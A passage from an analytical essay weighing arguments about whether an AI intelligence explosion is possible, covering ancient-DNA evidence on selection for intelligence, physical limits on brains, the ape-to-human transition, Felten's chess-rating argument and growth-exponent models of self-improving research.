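
The same study is the largest attempt so far to observe human selection directly. Akbari and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people. For each genetic variant, they tested whether it had become steadily more or less common than people's ancestry would predict.

They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it is linked to a trait in people today. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose too. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago. It was spread over many variants, and the signals disappeared only after the researchers dropped at least 449 regions of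 DNA from the analysis.

These are standard deviations of the score, not of IQ. If the score explains 9% of the variance in test results, one standard deviation of the score corresponds to 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, and a rise of 0.74 corresponds to about 3 IQ points. But the score misses most of the relevant variants. If those changed in proportion and heritability is 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a total rise of about 18 points and a selection differential of about 0.1 points per generation, a third of the value in the 60-point example. This estimate assumes that the variants affected thinking in the same way thousands of years ago as they do now.

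Akbari and colleagues warn against that assumption. For most of the period, nobody took intelligence tests or went to school, and the variants linked to these traits overlap heavily with those linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Selection may have acted on how the body uses food and changed the test-score variants as a side effect. The researchers found no sign of selection on the variants linked to brain volume.

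Migration can also look like selection, as *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) explains. If people of different ancestry also live in different conditions, researchers can mistake the effects of those conditions for effects of genes. The polygenic score then changes when migration changes the mix of ancestry, even without selection. In the data of Akbari and colleagues, the score for height seemed to show an extremely clear trend, which vanished after a correction for ancestry.

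The result for schooling held up when the researchers used genetic effects measured in a population outside the region, where the same migrations couldn't have distorted them. It also appeared, more weakly, when they used effects measured by comparing members of the same family.

Other studies give a mixed picture. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* used 3,244 ancient genomes from the same part of the world, and also found that a genetic score for general cognition had risen. But the study links language to regions of DNA that changed unusually fast in our distant ancestors, and the part of the score from those regions stayed flat. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection for or against variants linked to dyslexia in the past 15,000 years.

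A negative result in this field is weak evidence. Colbran and colleagues estimate that even in Europe, where they have the most data, their test would detect only about half of the variants that change the number of offspring by 2%. Most variants that affect the brain have far smaller effects.

Selection has also changed direction. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% of gene copies by 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become common. Variants linked to longer schooling became rarer in Iceland during the last century, although the long-term trend was for them to become more common. If selection on intelligence also reversed, it could have been fairly strong at times and still have produced little net change.

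### Physical limits on neurons

Even if extra intelligence had always led to more offspring, physics would make a much larger brain inefficient. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its signals by only about 40%, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide. If a brain doubled in diameter, its longest axons would have to be twice as long and, to keep delays the same, four times as wide. Each would then use about eight times as much energy.

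In practice, larger brains have longer signal delays. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Larger brains also have fewer direct connections for their size, and wiring takes up a larger share of their volume.

Shrinking the neurons would help, but thinner axons are noisier. An axon produces its signals by opening tiny pores called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A wide axon has so many channels that a few random openings don't matter. According to the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, axons become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, when a single channel can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons already produce about six false signals a second, and if they were slightly thinner they would produce more than a hundred.

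Animals have evolved ways around some of these limits. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates most neurons stay small. According to Scientific American, a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain.

The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have circuits with the same basic arrangement for tasks such as smell and navigation, which might mean there is little room to improve on it. Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit, and told Scientific American, in *The Limits of Intelligence*, that diminishing returns are more likely. His view is good support for a sceptic's claims about brains, but several of the reasons why returns to neural tissue diminish don't apply to computers.

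| Limit on brains | Does it apply to computers? |
|---|---|
| The head must fit through the birth canal | No |
| The body must find enough food | Computers need electricity, but a power station can supply far more than a body can |
| Long connections slow signals down | Yes, but signals in optical fibre travel about two million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals |
| Small parts are noisy | Yes, but engineers can add error correction or change the materials |
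| New designs must build on old ones | Only partly, since engineers can start again |
| Each individual has to learn from scratch | No, because a trained model can be copied |

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. The data centre can't necessarily do the thinking of five million people, because computers may need far more energy for the same work. But its size and power use aren't limited, as a brain's are, by what an animal can carry and how much food it can find.

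Chips have a similar noise problem. When a transistor's features shrink below about 10 nanometres, one stray atom of boron can make it unreliable. Engineers can switch to a different kind of transistor, while evolution has to modify parts that already work in a living animal. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares evolution's task to building a battleship out of altered aeroplane parts.

### Surviving children and solved problems

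Suppose that problem-solving ability rises in direct proportion to brain size x, with no diminishing returns at all, and that the number of surviving offspring relative to some baseline is

1 + 0.2x − 0.1x².

The middle term is the offspring gained by solving problems, and the last is the offspring lost to supporting the brain. Offspring reach their maximum of 1.1 at x = 1, so selection stops enlarging the brain there. An animal with a brain twice that size would solve twice as many problems but leave 9% fewer offspring. If the loss were a tenth as large, making the last term 0.01x², selection would enlarge the brain until x = 10.

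Evolution could also have stopped at x = 1 because a larger brain would have solved hardly any more problems. The stopping point is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is true. The fly experiment gives some reason to favour the first, since better learning was available and the flies that had it did learn more, but they competed less well as larvae.

A human example comes from Iceland, where people with more of the genetic variants linked to longer schooling had fewer children in the last century. This doesn't mean that education stopped helping Icelanders solve problems. If their descendants become slightly less inclined to study, it will be because people with these variants had smaller families.

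The benefits of intelligence also depend on the knowledge and tools available. A brilliant person 50,000 years ago had no writing, no mathematics and few people to learn from, so even great ability might have brought little extra food. An AI system starts with most of what people have written down and can use modern laboratories and computers. The returns to intelligence among hunter-gatherers could therefore have been low for reasons that no longer apply.

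AI companies select for problem-solving far more directly than evolution did, because they test their models on problems and keep the ones that do best. They still have to weigh better performance against its cost, which could rise steeply, as it did when halving the error rate on ImageNet took hundreds of times as much computing. A sceptic can reasonably argue that such costs will stop an intelligence explosion, but would have to base the argument on the cost of chips, data and research. Bigger brains were limited mostly by the need for more food, harder childbirth and slower-growing children, which AI companies don't face.

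## Does the step from apes to humans show rising returns?

Natural selection enlarged the human brain for millions of years before it stopped, and humans took over the planet. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues from this history that returns to intelligence don't diminish, at least not by much. The history is good evidence against steeply falling returns up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence that returns rise, because culture grew along with the brain and may explain most of humans' success.

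### Brains and dates

Natural selection, which can only act on random changes, worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals. If better brains had become far harder to find, such a slow process should have nearly stalled as our ancestors became cleverer. Typical estimates of brain size from fossil skulls show no such stall.

| | First appeared | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
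|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million years ago | 850 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.3 million years ago | 1,350 |

The first step added 400 cubic centimetres to the brain in 2.2 million years, and the next added 500 in 1.7 million. The brain grew at about the same proportional rate in both periods, doubling roughly every two and a half million years. It ended up three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's.

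If each doubling of brain size had instead taken ten times as long as the last, the second would have needed about 25 million years, and our brains would be only about 5% larger than those of early *Homo erectus*. The record also rules out models in which a gain like the one from ape to human always requires a hundredfold increase in hardware.

Yudkowsky used the same reasoning against the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, who argued in 2012 that the recent history of neuroscience and AI points to a slowdown, not an explosion. He replied that natural selection doesn't fit a curve on which more and more design effort yields less and less intelligence. Getting from *Australopithecus* to humans took less than a hundredth as long as getting from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, whereas on such a curve it might have taken a hundred times as long.

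Milder diminishing returns are harder to rule out. If each doubling took one and a half times as long as the last, the average modern brain would be about 1,200 cubic centimetres, well within the range of living people. Brain volume is also only a proxy for intelligence. To the objection that the named fossils may not mark equal improvements, Yudkowsky replies that tools, campfires and throats suited to speech also seem to have improved steadily or faster. This is only an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring those improvements.

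Yudkowsky also argues from the energy that brains use. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 19% of its energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and the animal would use the spare energy elsewhere, just as someone whose room is already bright enough saves money by switching to efficient bulbs. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He concludes that better-organised brains made extra neurons more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, cheaper light can lead people to spend more on lighting.

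But if cooking made more calories available, as Herculano-Houzel thinks, selection could have enlarged the brain even while each extra neuron helped less than the one before. Brain size also eventually stopped increasing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky allows that the benefit to offspring may have levelled off.

He also thinks that if returns fell, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Many animals are poisonous, for example, and no single species is far more poisonous than all the others. However, humans may have wiped out our closest competitors. Neanderthals survived until about 40,000 years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, blame humans for the extinction of all other hominids.

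### Brains or culture?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming, writing, engines and rockets all came in the last 12,000 or so, without any growth in the brain. Even the 18-point rise in IQ that one could read into the ancient DNA wouldn't enable foragers to build rockets without knowledge accumulated over many generations. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, therefore distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technology.

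Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes that AI won't be to us what we are to chimpanzees. He calls the gap between humans and chimpanzees a zero-to-one difference because we have symbolic language and cumulative culture, which a species can gain only once.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that humans achieved far more than apes because they crossed a one-time threshold, when they became able to build on each other's thinking. Going from building on none of each other's thinking to building on 1% of it might multiply a civilization's achievements far more than going from 1% to 99%. He replies that the printing press only improved on writing, yet the gains that followed it seem larger than those from writing itself. He also finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold, since humans can't copy their minds or rewrite their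 code.

A simple model shows how culture could turn a small change in brains into a large gain. Suppose each generation learns a share p of what the last one knew and adds one discovery of its own. The stock of knowledge K settles where K = pK + 1, so

K = 1 / (1 − p).

If people learn half of what their parents knew, the stock settles at 2 discoveries. If they learn 90%, it settles at 10, while 95% gives 20 and 99% gives 100. The same formula gives the average number of steps before a first error, with each generation counted as a step. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a discussion opened by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland that support the same conclusion. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the number of times people can expect to pass it on.

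So slightly better memory or clearer speech could have greatly increased what a society knew, even if no single brain became much better at solving problems. But the largest gains in this model come as copying approaches perfection, so it doesn't support Vinding's view that the gain has already happened. People still copy knowledge badly, whereas a trained AI can be duplicated exactly. The model probably exaggerates how much remains to be gained, though, because books already preserve a great deal that no living person remembers.

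Culture also depended on human brains. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly to one another would probably still not understand linear algebra, even after a million years. Neither brains nor culture would have produced much alone, so we can't divide the credit between them.

Quintin Pope's essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason not to expect a repeat of the jump from apes to humans. He estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, so passing on even a little made an enormous difference. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they don't train a mind from scratch and then discard everything it learned each time they make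 a small change to its design.

### A change of target

Returns could have diminished despite these dates if selection on brains grew stronger over time, which Yudkowsky thinks likely. If selection was five times as strong after *Homo erectus* appeared, the 1.7 million years since then included as much selection as 8.5 million years at the old rate. An improvement equal to the previous one would then have taken almost four times as much selection.

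His answer comes from population genetics. A new mutation that raises the number of offspring by a share s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. Spreading through a population of N takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With 500,000 individuals, a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread, while a 0.01% advantage takes about 260,000, which is roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Improvements worth that little would usually have vanished, so he argues that the value of each successive improvement can't have fallen very far.

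However, this limit applies to offspring, not problem-solving. Yudkowsky concedes that a tiny advantage in cleverness could bring many more children if everyone wanted the cleverest partner. Many small genetic changes can also shift a population's average intelligence without any one of them spreading to everybody.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the jump from apes to humans shows a change in what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees don't depend on science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at either could have gone unused for millions of years. Once such abilities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, evolution could improve them quickly. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly.

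One reply in Ngo's discussion compares this to a physics student who turns to abstract algebra after years of related mathematics and learns it unusually fast. A test of algebra alone would show a sudden jump, even though the student's physics had improved gradually. Ngo was doubtful. He gave a 50% chance to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture throughout, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will continually optimise for whatever makes their systems more capable. He thought developers might spend long periods looking in the wrong direction, then find a simple change with a large effect.

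When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the point, Yudkowsky answered that the jump is evidence about minds as well as evolution. Selection for making hand axes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also work out how to build a nuclear plant. Evolution did this by adding relatively few genes to an ape, so he argued that some designs must allow a small change to bring a wide range of new abilities.

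Christiano and Yudkowsky each have a point. If Christiano is right, evolution selected only weakly for technological ability before the jump, so we can't infer from its timetable how much effort the jump required. That weakens the argument from dates but doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim that small changes can have broad effects. So far, AI has developed more as Christiano expected. METR's time horizons have grown fairly steadily at an exponential rate, which has recently increased, with no leap like the one from apes to humans.

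### An ordinary primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's work suggests that the change in the brain may have been small. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected balance between the cerebral cortex and the rest of the brain. Only the number of neurons is remarkable, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to changes in a few genetic regulators, which let the fast growth of the foetal brain continue into early infancy.

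The comparison between ape and human brains could support either side. An optimist about AI can argue that tripling an ape's neurons was enough to produce a species that reached the Moon, and that a company can triple its computing power much faster than evolution could triple a brain's neurons. A sceptic can argue that the human brain is too ordinary to explain rockets, so culture must explain them.

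Yudkowsky himself doubts that brain size was the main cause. Selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so he thinks our ancestors would have become human much sooner if they had needed only larger brains. He attributes most of the change to better algorithms. Neuron counts can't rule this out, because they don't measure what the neurons compute. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ.

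### Chollet's case and the reply

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, took the argument from culture furthest in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that all intelligence is specialised because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. A human brain, for example, is specialised for human life and might not survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus.

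Chollet thinks surroundings limit what any brain can do. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and even a gifted person 10,000 years ago had little to work with. People with exceptional IQs today don't take over the world. He places most of our intelligence outside the brain, in books, computers and science, and concludes that only a civilization can build a mind greater than a human one. He thinks a superhuman AI, like a person, couldn't design a mind better than its own by itself. Science already improves its own tools, yet Chollet thinks it advances at a steady pace because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

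Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) applies Chollet's arguments to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest of them have never built a rocket, but humans still went much further. The smartest people likewise tell us little about the limits of machines, because none of them had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster.

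Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, whereas we live in one world with regular patterns. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only a coin with that bias. A rule that learns from past tosses suits coins with any bias, and a person can also notice when heads and tails alternate. Each of these can handle more of the world's problems than the one before. Human intelligence is general enough to work on the Moon, an environment our ancestors did not evolve in.

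His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it overtook human players, who had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations of play and teaching.

The comparison with chimpanzees refutes the claim that an explosion is impossible, since Chollet's argument would also have ruled out humans, but it doesn't refute his account of where human power comes from. Go is also an unusually easy case, because its rules contain everything a program needs and a computer can play millions of games. Much of what civilization knows came from slow experiments in the world. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, suggesting that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, might speed up their progress only 50-fold.

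### A biased sample

Intelligent life might evolve on almost every planet that has life, or on only one in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and it means we can't infer from our own existence that evolution produces intelligence easily.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people exist or a thousand, each in a numbered room, and someone learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. She would be certain to be in one of those rooms if ten people existed, but would have a 1% chance if a thousand did, so ten is now 100 times as likely as a thousand. Under the self-indication assumption,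 her existence also favours the larger population by a factor of 100, which brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom admit that favouring this view almost regardless of the biological evidence may seem objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, we need evidence that observer selection bias can't explain.

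Animals outside our own line of descent provide some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Any observers will find that the abilities their own evolution required arose at least once, but those abilities need not have arisen twice. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and learned to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, which belong to a third line, may be about as clever as nonhuman great apes.

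So getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's intelligence probably didn't require extraordinary luck. The shared ancestor might still have had the right kind of neuron by luck, and we don't know whether a brain like an octopus's could be scaled up to human level. Shulman also allows that the step from such animals to humans might have been hard.

The timing of evolution limits how many lucky steps there could have been. If burglars have one hour to pick several locks in a row, and each lock takes ten or a hundred hours on average, few will succeed. Those who do will have spent about as long on the harder locks as on the easier ones, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. If our evolution needed several lucky steps, they should likewise be spread roughly evenly across Earth's history. With seven of them in 5.5 billion habitable years, the chance that the last two came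 within 6 million years of each other is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one lucky step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

A single improbable evolutionary step would be enough to mislead us about the returns to intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks even one is implausible in so short a time, but that assumes the wait for it began when the human line split from other apes. If animals as clever as crows or monkeys had already existed for tens of millions of years, the wait could have been long even though the step happened recently.

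A step that was hard for evolution may still be easy for engineers. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because a partly formed wheel is no use to an animal. AI developers can also study the human brain, while evolution had no example to copy.

### From apes to machines

This history can't show what happens to returns above the human level, because no animal in it was much more intelligent than we are. Yudkowsky argues that we have no reason to expect improvement to become much harder just beyond the point humans happen to have reached. That seems right for brains, since we are the first species on Earth to build a technological civilization, and the first to manage something is often barely able to do it. But improvement could become much harder at that point for AI, because models that learn from human writing may match people more easily than they surpass them.

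An AI system starts with human culture, so it can't repeat the gain our ancestors made by acquiring language and shared knowledge, though it may gain by copying knowledge more exactly and using more of it at once. A sceptic who credits culture with nearly all of human success can therefore reasonably doubt that tripling an AI's size would have an effect like that of the step from apes to humans.

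Human evolution also lacked the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires. *Homo erectus* couldn't redesign its children's brains, so the improvements came from natural selection. Yudkowsky reasons that if steady selection pressure produced steady gains, a designer that became more capable with each gain would improve faster and faster. His conclusion follows if equal gains keep taking about the same effort, but we can't learn from skulls and stone tools whether that would be true for a machine.

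## If exponential inputs buy only linear gains in skill, can self-improvement still run away?

Self-improvement can still run away, because the skill gained from more computing is weak evidence of how much faster a more skilled machine would improve itself. Sceptics often cite computer chess, where programs improved at a steady pace for decades while computers became about a million times more powerful. The implications for self-improvement depend on what a chess rating measures and on how the capability already reached affects the speed of progress.

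### Felten's chess argument

On the Princeton CITP blog, Felten plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s to 2018. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line, by about 50 points a year. Over the same period, computing power doubled every 18 months and chess algorithms improved at a similar rate, so exponential growth in the inputs produced only linear growth in skill.

Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Each doubling of a machine's intelligence would add only a fixed amount to its ability as a designer, so the speed of progress would depend on the logarithm of intelligence:

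dI/dt = log I.

Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T log T. If it starts at 2 and we measure time in years, it reaches about 500 after a century and about 7,800 after a thousand years. Intelligence is then about sixteen times higher after ten times as long, which is only slightly faster than linear growth and far from an explosion.

Felten, who had studied how much more computers can achieve as their resources grow, found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it. He thought that believers in an explosion had to explain why design would be different.

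Thorstad cites a survey that covers Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, as well as chess. In all five fields, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew at best linearly, and in weather prediction this is because the weather is chaotic.

### Is Elo the right scale?

Arpad Elo devised the usual chess ratings, which predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings. We can make exactly the same predictions by giving each player a strength,

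S = 10^(rating/400),

and expecting player A to score S_A / (S_A + S_B) against player B. A player with twice the opponent's strength then scores two points for every one the opponent scores.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, apart from some constants. The straight line on Felten's graph therefore means that strength grows exponentially, increasing by a third each year and doubling every 2.4 years.

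| Years of progress | Elo points gained | Strength (start = 1) | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The same progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third and almost finished in the fourth.

Felten answered this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the two scales are mathematically equivalent, but thought Elo was more natural. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to use Elo for ranking people, but not for thinking that a designer's speed depends on a number like an Elo rating rather than on a number like strength.

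One reader objected that we can only rank players, so any number we give their skill is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but replied that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even with such a measure, progress can look slow or fast depending on whether we track the error rate or the time between errors.

Returns in chess diminish even when we measure strength rather than rating points. At 50 points a year, strength took eight years to grow tenfold, while computing power grew about 40-fold. But these returns diminish much more slowly than the logarithm in Felten's equation implies. Each doubling of computing power multiplied strength by about 1.5, whereas a logarithm would have added a fixed amount. Some of the gain came from better algorithms, so computing power alone would have increased strength by less.

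Felten also expected progress to level off on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A player who errs on 1% of her moves and makes 50 moves a game makes a mistake about once every two games. Even if she loses all of those games, she breaks even against a perfect opponent in the rest and scores at least 25% overall, which puts her within about 200 rating points of perfection. Felten cited research that placed perfect play at around 3,600, with the best programs already at 3,400 to 3,500.

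*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives a later program, Stockfish 13, a rating of 3,630. Different rating lists aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't refute the estimate. The benchmark does support the idea of levelling off, since each further increase in computing added fewer Elo points to a given program. Chess certainly has a ceiling, as does any task with a fixed best answer. Machine design must have one too, but we have no similar estimate of how close today's AI is to it.

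### What survives a change of scale

Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence by its logarithm. The shape of the graph depends on the measure chosen, so neither sceptics nor believers can rely on it.

Thorstad asks defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and says nobody has. METR's time horizon, first published after his paper, has grown exponentially for years. But this is a weak answer to Thorstad, because anyone can make a linear measure exponential by rescaling it. We would learn more from a measure on which twice the score meant twice as much research done.

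Some facts are the same whether we measure skill in Elo or in strength, such as how long programs took to go from beating club players to beating the world champion.

Another such fact, which Ord identifies, is whether capability would reach infinity in a finite time. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. But if a quantity merely grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not. For example, e^(t²) eventually outgrows every exponential, but its logarithm, t², grows more slowly than any exponential.

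The exception is a scale with a top, such as percentage correct, which stops at 100% even when time between failures goes to infinity.

### Chess programs didn't design their successors

Even if everyone agreed on the scale, Felten's graph wouldn't show whether self-improvement can run away. It shows how much skill people got from better computers and algorithms, and no program on it used its skill at chess to build the next one.

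Suppose we had a rating for skill at designing AI, and each doubling of a machine's intelligence added 100 points to it, as in Felten's argument. The consequences would depend on what 100 points do for research:

- If they add five useful ideas a year, intelligence grows only a little faster than a straight line.
- If they double the number of useful ideas, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential.
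- If they triple the number, growth is faster than exponential.

The graph of ratings against intelligence would look the same in all three cases.

Walsh thinks believers in an intelligence explosion confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them to improve the learning algorithm. People also find it easier to learn a new task than to become better at learning in general.

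That was a fair description of AI in 2016. It no longer fits systems that write most of the code at a leading AI company, although writing code is only part of the work. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* with Good's point that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. He still calls the objection probably Walsh's best, because nobody knows how much room for improvement such a machine would find.

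### Shrinking steps can add up to anything

Like Chalmers, Walsh describes a system in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. If it starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, it never passes 2.

Shrinking steps don't always have a limit. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series,

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + ...,

which grows beyond any number. The third and fourth terms together come to more than a half, and so do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen and so on without end.

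This refutes the idea that diminishing returns must lead to a ceiling. But the harmonic series is a poor model of an explosion, because its sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. At one improvement a day, passing 10 would take about 34 years and passing 20 would take about 750,000. We also need to know how long each improvement takes, which neither series specifies.

### The growth exponent

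The simplest model that includes time is

dA/dt = kA^g.

A is capability on some chosen scale, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent g describes the feedback from capability to the speed of progress. Each doubling of capability multiplies that speed by 2^g, so it stays the same if g is 0, doubles if g is 1 and quadruples if g is 2.

If capability starts at 1, the time it takes to reach a level A is

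t = (A^(1−g) − 1) / (k(1 − g)),

or ln A / k when g is exactly 1. When g is above 1, A^(1−g) shrinks towards zero as A grows, so t can never exceed 1 / (k(g − 1)). Capability reaches infinity by that date, and its graph has a vertical asymptote there. With k equal to 1 a year, the model gives these results:

| g | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Vertical asymptote |
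|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 19 years | 61 years | 1,998 years | None |
| 0.8 | 9 months | 31 months | 15 years | 74 years | None |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 7 years | 14 years | None |
| 1.1 | 8 months | 4 months | 5 years | 7.5 years | After 10 years |

At g = 0.8 returns diminish, since doubling capability raises the speed of progress by only 74%, but capability still grows a thousandfold in 15 years. If k were three times as large, that growth would take five years, the same as for the system with g = 1.1. Progress can therefore be fast even when g is below 1, although it won't run away to infinity.

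At g = 0.8, growth speeds up in absolute terms (units per year) but slows in relative terms (per cent per year), a distinction Thorstad draws. By the time capability has grown a thousandfold, it is gaining 251 times as many units per year as at the start. But its relative growth rate has fallen from 100% a year to 25%, so each doubling takes longer than the last. An explosion in the usual sense, with ever shorter doublings, requires g above 1.

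Whether growth has a vertical asymptote matters less than it seems. According to a table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, capability at g = 0.999 grows like the thousandth power of time and never reaches infinity, while at g = 1.001 it reaches infinity after a thousand years if k = 1. The first thousandfold gain takes 6.93 years at g = 0.999 and 6.88 years at g = 1.001, so nobody could tell the two systems apart in practice.

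Real progress won't follow the equation exactly, but *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that bounds on its speed can be enough to determine whether capability reaches infinity in finite time. If the speed always stays at or above kA^g for some g greater than 1, capability reaches infinity no later than the equation predicts. If the speed never rises above kA, capability doesn't reach infinity in any finite time.

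### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that breaks the exponent into parts. In his model, technology A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Two teams may make the same discovery, and large groups are harder to coordinate, so twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 52%.

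The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If β is 0.5, each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 41% more research. With a fixed number of researchers, technology would grow more slowly than exponentially. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by adding a growing population, which supplies more and more researchers.

An AI company could add researchers much faster. Let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much work the AI does with a given amount of computing. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With computing power C, the number of researchers is L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

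dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

So if C stays fixed, the growth exponent is

g = 1 + λ − β.

It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or equivalently, whenever the research returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1. If research effort doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is enough to raise A^β by the same factor and so double efficiency r times.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then g = 1.1 and r = 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the larger research workforce does 52% more research, but the next doubling needs only 41% more, so it takes about 7% less time than the last one. If β is 0.8 instead, then g = 0.8 and r = 0.75. The next doubling needs 74% more research, so it takes about 15% longer.

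Ideas get harder to find in both cases, as Thorstad's evidence from drugs and semiconductors suggests. Whether self-improvement runs away depends on whether the machines add research faster than the difficulty rises. Estimates of r for AI research are uncertain, but in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Eth (2025) take the evidence to suggest that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

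Ord uses r for the exponent g, not the research returns ratio. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold at 1, but their values can differ. An r of 1.1 in his paper corresponds to a research returns ratio of 1.2 if λ is 0.6, and 1.5 if λ is 0.3.

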